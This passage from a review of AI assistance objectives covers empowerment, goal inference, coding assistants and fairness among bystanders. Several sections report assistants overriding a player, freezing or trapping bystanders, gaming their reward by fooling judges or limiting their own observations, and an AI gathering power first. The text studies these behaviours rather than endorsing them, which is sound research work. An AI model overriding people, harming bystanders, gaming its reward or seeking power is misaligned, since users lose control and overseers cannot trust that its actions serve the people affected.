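Temptation matters because an assistant can identify a goal correctly and still do harm by serving it. Suppose the woman reaches for the coffee at eleven at night. She may want coffee, or she may want to sleep and be giving in to a habit. If she would be equally likely to reach for the coffee in either case, the robot can't use that action to tell which is true. Its decision then depends only on its prior and how bad it thinks a poor night's sleep would be for her.

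Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to help people achieve the goals they value most, "rather than those we appear to be acting towards". In principle, an assistance game can represent this, since θ can include a woman's wish not to be tired tomorrow as well as her wish for coffee tonight. The robot could also use other evidence, such as her putting the coffee on the top shelf this afternoon. But it has to assume that putting the coffee away reflects what she values better than reaching for it does, which is another normative assumption.

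Getting that assumption wrong is also harmful. A robot that treats every late coffee as a lapse is paternalistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that assistants may reduce people's autonomy, and they call for assistants to get the consent of the people they help. The robot could ask the person in the afternoon what it should do at eleven that night, but she may give a different answer when the time comes.

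Her goal may also harm someone else, and the robot's score includes that harm only as far as she cares about it.

### Where the reason to help comes from

An assistant can infer a person's goal perfectly and have no reason to serve it, like the robot whose maker earned a commission on delivered meals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns that people want coffee by watching them in the morning, but shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Their solution is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. They contrast this with an employee, who has their own desires that an employer has to work around.

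A robot with the opposite objective could use the same tea and soup calculation with the sign of her payoff reversed, as in Ullman and colleagues' model of helpers and hinderers. Laying out the tea things would then be worth 10 − 14*p*, so the robot would clutter her counter whenever it was less than 71% sure that she wanted tea. Kumar and Steyvers likewise supplied their human helpers' motive, by encouraging them to cooperate.

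Much smaller changes to the objective can also make an assistant work against the person. To reduce noise in training, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their Minecraft assistant only for the blocks it placed or removed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from building so that it could do the work instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on people's approval can gain by fooling them, and that the shared reward in a true assistance game removes this incentive because it depends on whether the assistant met the person's real goal. This works in Minecraft because the program that computes the reward has the blueprint of the house. They propose that, for an assistant that talks to people, one language model play a person with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed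 it. The assistant would then have no reason to fool the simulated person, but it could still gain by fooling the judge, and no one has an equivalent of the blueprint for a real person's goals.

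## Assistants that increase a person's options

Some researchers have built assistants that try to increase what a person can do and leave the choice to her, without inferring her goal.

These assistants measure what a person is able to do by her empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as something an agent could seek for itself. Their advice to an agent that doesn't know what to do was to "keep your options open". They pointed out that money, high status among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello all let whoever has them do more later.

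### Counting outcomes in bits

Empowerment builds on mutual information, which depends on how often a person takes each action. If both buttons on a stove work but she presses one of them nine times out of ten, her action and the result share only 0.47 bits. Klyubin and colleagues instead take the highest value that any pattern of choices could give, which engineers call channel capacity:

empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing, of I(actions; resulting state)

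The two buttons then give one bit, however often she presses each.

When each action has only one possible outcome, a person's empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. Suppose she is standing in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. She can reach four rooms, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a crate blocks two of the doors, trying either of those leaves her in the hall. She can then end up in either of two rooms or the hall, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment will move the crate, because that raises it by 0.42 bits.

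The robot doesn't need to know which room she wants. It calculates only what she can do and what would happen as a result, so it needs no list of possible goals, which might omit the right one. It also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a wish from a habit. It still needs to know what actions she can take and how the flat works.

Empowerment depends on reliability as well as the number of outcomes. If each stove button produces the other button's result one time in ten, the two buttons give only 0.53 bits. Death reduces empowerment to zero, because no action makes any difference afterwards.

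In one of their simulations, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on a grid. A box that the agent can't move lowers the agent's empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises the agent's empowerment over five moves from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. This increase disappears if the agent can't perceive the box, so the score depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

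### Random futures and a hovering spacecraft

Calculating empowerment exactly can take far too long. An agent with six possible actions has about 60 million ways to spend its next ten moves. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", used a shortcut. Their program simulates a few random sequences of actions and measures how widely the end states are spread:

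reward = reward for the task + *c* × variance of the end states

Spread is only a rough guide to the number of options. If a person can reach points 0 and 10 on a line, she has two options (1 bit) and the variance is 25. If she can reach points 0, 1, 2 and 3, she has four options (2 bits), but the variance is only 1.25.

Du and colleagues first tested an assistant in a small grid, where blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant could move the blocks, but it couldn't see the goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid.

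| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal, any square possible | 50% | 2.3 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Counts the end states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Measures their spread | 100% | 6.7 |

Inferring the person's goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that increased the person's options would have removed the block.

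In a second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but wasn't given the flags' location. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the spread of end states, and 17% of the time when it didn't. The better copilot had learned to slow the craft down and keep it steady.

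However, both copilots also earned reward for landing, and the weight *c* on the spread was only 0.001. When Du and colleagues set *c* too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go almost anywhere until it lands. The experiment is good evidence that giving empowerment a small weight can improve an assistant that has another objective, but it counts against using empowerment alone.

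### Influence that a person really uses

Channel capacity includes things that a person could do but never would. Suppose she has a safe but doesn't know its four-digit code. One of the 10,000 codes would open it, so the safe adds a full bit to her score, and telling her the code would add nothing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead. This is the influence that a person's actions have under the way she actually behaves, not under the best possible behaviour. It is the mutual information between her current action and a later state, added up over time with a discount:

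effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × I(her action at *t*; later state | state at *t*)

If she is only guessing codes, the safe now gives her almost nothing, and telling her the code gives her real control.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between potential empowerment, its term for the channel capacity, and effective empowerment. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to a peak with many trails leading down and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment takes the trails.

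Effective empowerment can also fail to track what helps a person. If the woman in the hall only ever uses two of the four doors, an assistant maximizing her effective empowerment gains nothing by moving a crate away from the other two, even if she stopped trying them because of the crate. If she makes tea every morning without fail, an observer can predict her choice, so her effective empowerment is zero even though she gets exactly what she wants.

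Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment with neural networks. One turns the situation and both agents' actions into a list of numbers, φ. Another leaves out the person's action and produces φ′, and a third turns a later state into ψ. During training, the networks learn to match each situation with the state that really followed it and not with states from other moments. This is contrastive learning. The assistant's reward is then

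r = (φ − φ′)ᵀψ ≈ log [P(later state | her action) / P(later state)]

where both probabilities also take the current situation into account. The reward is high when knowing what she did makes the result much easier to predict. If she tries all four doors equally often and none is blocked, knowing which she tried raises the probability of a room from 25% to 100%, which is worth 2 bits. With the crate in place, she stays in the hall half the time, and knowing that she tried a blocked door is worth only 1 bit. The average falls to 1.5 bits, so the assistant learns to move the crate.

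They also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well the person does. If she is noisily rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × her average reward

where *e* is about 2.72 and her reward lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees her at least 0.54. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 doubles that minimum, but if she was already getting 0.7, it need not make her any better off.

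The theorem depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that her rewards are spread evenly, so that before the assistant knows anything about her, every state is equally likely to matter. In a real kitchen, she is much more likely to want a hot meal than a spoon on the floor. The second is that she can eventually reach every state, which excludes permanent losses.

Ji and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the first assumption. They prove a similar guarantee for worlds with a finite number of states and evenly spread rewards. With uneven rewards, a highly empowered state may not help the person once their goal becomes clear. In worlds that vary continuously, even unlimited empowerment can bring an arbitrarily small benefit.

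Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
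| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant did best in all three, but the other trained assistants rarely beat random moves, which makes the result less impressive. In one game, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced soup sooner, but adding to the partner's pot gave the partner's action more effect.

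No real people took part. The method also assumes that the assistant can see everything the person does, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit this to earn reward without helping.

### Finishing only the obvious part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to tools that suggest code while a programmer types. A long suggestion often starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Their assistant, Empower, learns to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

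To make a training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each following token is, where a token is a word or part of one. The method keeps the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

length = largest *i* for which −log₂ P(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

With η = 0.32, the probability of the whole continuation must stay above 80%. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 97%, which multiply to 83%. If the fourth token has a probability of 30%, the product falls to 25%, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Training doesn't require anyone to rate suggestions or explain what the program is for.

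Eighteen people tried the assistant on short Python problems and compared it with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
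| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other model, so they preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. They also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance with so few people.

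Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so people may simply have liked shorter ones. The simulated results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. In one comparison, a language model playing the programmer accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and only 32% of Empower's, but it solved 28% of the problems with Empower and 16% with the other assistant. Across three assistant models and two simulated programmers, the success rate was between 17% and 28% with Empower, and between 7% and 20% with the best alternative in each comparison. These were all competition problems, which differ a good deal from ordinary programming work.

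It is less clear that empowerment explains the success. Ellis and colleagues show that a token's unpredictability sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry about the future, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. But unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. Whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "sum" is hard to predict and makes almost no difference. A predictable token can also be the one that matters, as when the model assigns 95% probability to "less than" but the programmer needs "less than or equal to". The method uses predictability as a proxy for empowerment, and empowerment as a proxy for benefit to the programmer.

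The people in the study also used a version trained with η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above about 6%. The suggestion would then have included the 30% token in the example. The assistant that people liked was therefore trained to make some real choices for them.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training doesn't protect people's control over their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that only a small percentage involved severe disempowerment, but that potentially disempowering conversations happen thousands of times a day. It also suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage such conversations.

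### Options that matter and options that don't

Counting outcomes gives a trivial option the same value as a vital one. Suppose the hall has only two doors, to the kitchen and the bedroom, and a crate blocks the kitchen. In one step, the woman can end up in the bedroom or stay in the hall. She has one bit, as she did before the crate arrived, so the robot has no reason to move the crate, although she can't get to her food. Looking further ahead would help, but only because a kitchen leads to many further states. If the crate blocked her medicine cupboard, the robot might still prefer to open a room full of movable chairs.

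Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this objection. They compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person is to attain each of a range of possible goals, which they take from Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a proposal for sharing power among many people. Between these two measures they put "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about her goal from what happens. The four quantities always come in this order:

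minimum implied by attaining goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence of her actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

Suppose a person might want tea, soup, toast or eggs, and a panel with four buttons reliably makes whichever she chooses. Her success at all four goals implies at least 2 bits of each of the other quantities. But having more bits doesn't guarantee that she can achieve her goals. A panel that sets the kitchen lights to any of 256 colours and makes no food gives her 8 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would install the light panel instead of the food panel.

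Using goal revelation instead would exclude the lights, which have nothing to do with her goals, but it wouldn't measure whether she gets what she wants. If someone rewires the food panel so that every button makes the wrong dish, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell what she wanted. Goal revelation stays at 2 bits, but she never gets the right dish unless she learns the new wiring.

The measures also disagree in less contrived cases than these. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated random environments and found that the three scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They don't claim that any of the three would be a safe objective.

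### Choosing to have fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. No one wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

A simpler version of the problem appeared in an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. The other agent wanted a reward at the end of a narrow tunnel. The assistant got out of the way when it planned far enough ahead, but when it planned less far ahead it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer places to go once inside.

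Myers and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the reward produces an assistant that minimizes a person's influence, which someone could use against political opponents. In the hall, that robot would push crates in front of the doors. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that even with the original sign, an assistant that serves one person can reduce another person's influence.

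### The debate over "almost all we need"

Jacob Cannell defends empowerment as an objective for very capable AI in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay that started a long online debate. Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Health, knowledge and wealth help with nearly any long-term goal, so for an AI that plans far enough ahead, the best way to empower someone should be nearly the same as the best way to serve her goals. Her values may also change. An AI that had learned her current values in detail could hold her to them, but power would remain useful whatever she came to want. Truly empowering her would also include giving her power over the AI.

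Cannell admits that such an AI would be hard to recognize. It would probably begin by gathering power for itself so that it could help more later, and a selfish AI would begin the same way.

Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, objects that too many different values lead to the pursuit of power. Steiner compares a person's developing values to water running downhill and the pursuit of power to the ocean, where the water loses all trace of where it started. An AI that wants a person only to be powerful has a reason to stop her from using up her power, or to persuade her to want power for its own sake.

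Suppose her savings would let her do any one of 16 things this month, and a dinner out would leave her enough for only four. The dinner would lower her empowerment from 4 bits to 2, so the robot advises against it. If she saves the money, the robot will have the same reason to object next month. Savings help with almost any goal, but she has to spend them at some point to reach one.

Other commenters raised commitments such as a trip in a submarine or a protest in which people tie themselves to a tree. JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if someone decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell replied that a well-aligned AI should prevent suicide anyway, and another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. Another objection was that an AI could maximize a person's control by putting her in front of a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide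 the fate of the universe. She would have enormous influence but no way to direct it, much like someone using the rewired buttons.

One commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment isn't safe to maximize. Cannell answered that the game is too short for the argument to apply. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve the most options. This answer is reasonable for the spacecraft but doesn't work for the dinner, because planning further ahead makes saving look even better.

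Cannell accepts that empowerment favours saving over spending and covers only the long-term part of what people value, which is why the title includes "almost". For the short term, Cannell would have the AI learn people's values directly, and thinks this is much easier than learning their long-term values. That may be true, but the designer still has to decide where the long term begins. The assistant keeps the craft in the air if this cut-off is too early, and the woman never gets her dinner if it is too late. The commenter who cited the copilot doubted that any fixed cut-off would work.

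## When helping one person costs a bystander

The copilot, the cooking partner and the coding assistant each had one person to help, but the woman shares her flat with her son. If the robot moves a crate from the doors she uses to his bedroom door, it gives her more options but takes away some of his. He is a bystander, someone an assistant affects but does not serve.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak, Claire Jie Zhang and Max Kleiman-Weiner, studies this problem by comparing an assistant that pursues the user's goal with assistants that ignore it, all in a shared space. The first version of the work, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), tested only assistants that ignore the goal.

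### Measuring what the bystander loses

The measure builds on effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actions have in practice. The researchers add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole game, with later moves discounted, and compare two assistants:

disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random in the same room with the same two people. If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

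Suppose the son is awake and equally likely to stay in his room or go out to the hall. His choice gives him 1 bit at each step. If the trained robot leaves the crate against his door, he has 0 bits. A robot that moved at random might block the door 10% of the time, leaving him 0.9 bits on average. The trained robot therefore disempowers him by 0.9 bits per step. His mother, who can now use all four doors in the hall instead of two, gains 0.5 bits.

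Some earlier measures of an AI system's side effects are based on which states are still reachable, so they can miss this kind of loss. If the robot carried the son between his room and the hall whenever it chose, he would still get to both places. But his actions would no longer affect where he was, so his effective empowerment would be zero.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. An action here is a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, the ten together lower it by at least 3 bits. If the rest of the trained assistant's behaviour restores less than that, the bystander ends up with less empowerment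 than with the random assistant.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will choose trade-offs. The researchers do identify bottlenecks that the assistant can open or close, such as narrow hallways, as one kind of place where these trade-offs can easily arise.

### Three agents and some boxes

To find out how often disempowerment happens, the researchers built five-by-five grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square. Reaching it earns 1 point, and a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither can move a box or walk through one. The assistant learns by trial and error over games of 50 moves.

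The assistant has one of four levels of ability. At the first two, it has a body and can move only the boxes next to it. It can only push them at one level, and can push or pull them at the other. At the third, it has no body and can move any box on the grid. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four moves.

A program generated 400 layouts. It started the user in a spot with few ways out, put boxes beside the user, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

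| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's options | Serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move neighbouring boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The second assistant, which produced the 96% result, represents assistants that infer a person's goal and act on it. In this test it could see the user's goal, so its results are a best case for how well goal inference serves the user.

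The assistant that maximizes options disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it could move only the boxes beside it, so greater ability didn't always make things worse. This may be partly because the assistant that could move any box had no body and couldn't block anyone's path.

The two assistants differ most when they can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the assistant that serves the goal has more to gain from doing so, because a moving bystander can get between the user and the goal. The other assistant calculates the user's influence as if everyone else moved at random, so it already treats the bystander's movement as noise.

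In a hand-designed layout, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment also learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. Neither objective has a term for the bystander, so an assistant has a reason to freeze the bystander even if that helps the user only slightly.

### Harm that gains the user nothing

Some of the harm didn't help the user. In another hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box to the right, which shut the bystander in a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside instead. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective didn't reward doing so.

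The researchers made 110 versions of this layout by moving the goals and a key that each person had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the four exceptions, the goal's position in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. Disempowerment also occurred when the user and the bystander had different goals, so it didn't require them to compete for the same thing.

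An assistant can also disempower a bystander by doing nothing for them. In one case, the assistant leaves a bystander trapped in a corner by boxes. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved at random would sometimes have shifted a box and let the bystander out.

Whether neglect counts as disempowerment therefore depends on which robot is used as the reference. Suppose the crate was already against the son's door when the robot arrived, and a random robot would have cleared it half the time. A robot that ignores the crate then disempowers him by 0.5 bits per step relative to the random robot, but not at all relative to a robot that stands still all evening. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that no single default action suits every situation, and that a definition of harm should state what it compares against.

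A random reference is also lenient in some situations. If a random robot would block the son's door 10% of the time, a trained robot that blocks it 5% of the time counts as empowering him. His mother would probably compare the trained robot with having no robot.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) introduced this objective for agents that cooperate on a task. Yang and colleagues tried it in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

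The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Where it rose, it was about 2% higher than with a random assistant, so the remedy mostly prevented harm. The bystander also earned more reward than with the original assistant, but the user earned significantly less. In an example layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

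The household example shows when the user has to give something up. Moving the crate to the son's door gains his mother 0.5 bits and takes 1 bit from him. With a weight *w* on his empowerment, the move is worth

0.5 − *w* × 1

In the plain sum, *w* is 1, so the robot leaves the crate where it was and she can't use two of her doors. If *w* were below 0.5, the robot would move the crate. But if the hall has a corner where the crate blocks nobody, the robot puts it there for any positive *w*, and she loses nothing.

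*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent helps another even when it puts little weight on the other's score. Two agents each need the only key to a workshop to make a box. A selfish agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent returns it at any weight above 1/90. At a weight above 1, it also lets the other agent use the key first, which changes their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25.

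These agents give weight to the reward others can expect, so the designer needs to know what others want, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave as an open problem. An assistant that counts empowerment instead has to know what each bystander can do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders. Also, if the assistant weighted everyone equally, a user in a room with nine bystanders would get only a tenth of the total weight.

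Giving one bystander a large weight can harm another. In a second example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the owner's 20-point loss now counts as 200. The fence forces a third agent to take the longer route, even though the first agent cares about the third as much as about itself.

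They also propose a more cautious rule, which penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives it no credit for making them better off. Under this rule, the robot would have a reason not to put the crate against the son's door, but no reason to move a crate that was already there.

Protecting bystanders sometimes requires little sacrifice. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot to reach its destination among five walking people and rewarded it for their empowerment. The people took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their own destinations, the same as when they couldn't see the robot and so never had to avoid it. They took 10.7 seconds with a comparable robot that lacked this reward. The robot with the reward took 10.9 seconds to reach its destination,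 0.3 seconds longer than the other robot. However, it had no user whose interests could conflict with those of the people around it.

### From the grid to a home

The percentages in the table come from small, crowded grids and probably don't apply to homes or hospitals. Three agents, walls and boxes share 25 squares, so bottlenecks are likely. The layouts also start with boxes beside the user, which gives the assistant a strong reason to move them. The definition counts a loss of any size, so the table shows how often disempowerment occurs but not how severe it is.

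The bystander also follows a fixed rule and never learns from what the assistant does. A real son would shout, push back or start keeping his door open, which might reduce his losses.

The measure also has difficulty with people who aren't doing anything. Under the formal definition, a sleeping son has no effective empowerment, so blocking his door with a crate doesn't reduce it until he wakes. The program that estimates empowerment in the experiments avoids this problem by assuming that everyone moves at random. It has the person take a particular step, lets everyone move randomly for a few turns, and measures how much that first step reveals about where the person ends up. This accounts for the sleeping son, but it measures the influence of someone moving at random and may miss what matters to someone with a destination.

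Outside simulations, assistants built for one person already affect others. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants and recorded 118 separate risks. The other people were usually using the assistant too or communicating through it, but in 23 of 123 recorded roles they weren't using it directly. For example, one person's note-taking program records everyone at the meeting, and a voice assistant can mistake a nearby speaker for its user and change the user's request. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how common such problems are.

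A measure of where people can go would miss many of the risks in the review, because they concern private information. If the robot read the son's messages aloud to his mother while helping her find an address, the measure would show no harm to him, since he could still walk into every room in the flat.

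## An objective that shares power fairly among many people

An assistant that maximizes the sum of two people's empowerment can take away one person's only remaining choice. Suppose a move would raise the woman's empowerment from 5 bits to 6.5 and lower her son's from 1 bit to 0. The total rises by 0.5 bits, so the assistant makes the move.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an objective that would reject this move. They revised its mathematics in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The objective consists of five formulas, each built on the one before. Where possible, Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from axioms, which are conditions they think any acceptable measure should meet.

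### From one goal to a person's power

In this model, a goal is any condition that a person might want the world to meet, such as soup being on the table. The first formula gives C, her capability to attain it:

C = 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C one step later

C is her chance of attaining the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. If everything ends before the goal is met, C is 0. With γ = 0.9, an 80% chance of soup in two steps gives C = 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65. The chance comes from a model of how she would act, including her mistakes.

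The axioms require C to depend only on how likely each course of events is. C must be 0 exactly when she can't attain the goal and 1 exactly when she has, and better prospects at the next step must raise it. A prospect that two situations share must not affect which of them ranks higher. These conditions still permit formulas that transform the probabilities. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula and call that choice pragmatic.

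The second formula combines all her possible goals into her individual power, I:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

The axioms determine almost all of the formula for a person's power. All goals must count alike, greater capability must always mean more power, and an unattainable goal must add nothing. Goals for which her capability is the same in two situations must not affect the comparison between them. Together these conditions require a sum with one term per goal. Delaying every goal equally must not change which situation gives her more power, and this makes each term a power of C. Another axiom requires that she gain power if some of her capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that her total power across two unconnected parts of life be the sum of her power in each.

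This example uses ζ = 2 and ignores the discount and any goal that already holds. If one button reliably makes tea and another reliably makes soup, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so she has 1 bit. If instead the first button makes tea or coffee with equal probability, and the second makes soup or toast with equal probability, she can attain any one of four goals with a 50% chance. The sum is then 4 × 0.5² = 1, so she has 0 bits.

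Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits of power, while a person who gets one of the four at random, whatever she does, has −2 bits. But the 2026 rules exclude the random case that this argument relies on. They require every state to meet at least one possible goal, so nobody's power can fall below zero.

### Capabilities instead of channels

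Channel capacity is 1 bit for each pair of buttons, because what comes out always shows which button she pressed. It is also 1 bit for a safe whose four-digit code she doesn't know. Under the new measure, her capability to open the safe by guessing is 0.0001, which adds one hundred-millionth to the sum. Telling her the code raises that term to 1.

Heitzig and Potham's focus on what people can attain comes from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. For example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. Sen, however, was concerned with the lives that people have reason to value, and listing the capabilities that matter most is difficult. Heitzig and Potham avoid making such a list by counting every condition a person might want,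 including trivial and harmful goals.

The robot never tries to work out which goal the woman has. Heitzig and Potham's reasons are that people's goals change, their behaviour doesn't settle what those goals are, and any prediction remains uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about behaviour supports the second reason, but it also applies to this robot's model of what she would do for each goal she might have, because that model has to include assumptions about how she makes mistakes.

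### Sharing power between people

The third formula combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate, A:

A = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I))

With ξ = 1, someone who can reliably attain *n* goals adds 1/*n* to the sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher aggregate, A. Two people with 3 bits each add 1/8 + 1/8, so A is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, they add 1/32 + 1/2, and A is only 0.91, although the total is still 6 bits. The move that took the son's last bit would leave his mother with 6.5 bits and him with 0, and A would be −0.02, so the robot would have a reason to avoid it.

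The axioms require the aggregate to treat people alike, to rise whenever anyone gains power, and to stay the same when a person with unlimited power is added. Heitzig and Potham need only one of two further conditions. Either the aggregate rises when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, or some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. With the remaining technical axioms, either condition leads to the same formula and allows any ξ above zero.

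The value of ξ determines how well the objective protects someone's last choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person drops to zero, no gain to the others can make up for it if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 others. At ξ = 1, that is one other person. With two others, the robot could take away a person's only choice if this let each of the two attain five goals instead of two, because the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. Protecting that person against the interests of a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

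The aggregate also falls whenever another person of limited power joins the group. A third person at 3 bits lowers it from 2 to 1.42, although nobody has lost power. The robot can't exploit this because the model's list of people is fixed. If the list could change, the robot would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population size and who counts as human to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

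### Power over time, and a robot that doesn't fully maximize it

The fourth formula looks ahead. With γ now standing for the robot's own discount factor, the long-term score is

L = −log₂ (expected value of [sum over time of γᵗ × 2^(−η × A)]^ρ)

Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and the robot barely discounts the future. Two moments with an aggregate of 2 each give L = 1, while 3 followed by 1 gives 0.68. The formula also penalizes gambles. For a single moment, a guaranteed aggregate of 2 scores 2, while an even chance of 3 or 1 scores 1.68.

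The axioms require neither preference. They permit a plain discounted sum over time or a formula that favours concentrating power at one moment, and they allow a similar choice about risk. Heitzig and Potham choose positive values of η and ρ because they want the robot to keep people's power steady and reduce uncertainty.

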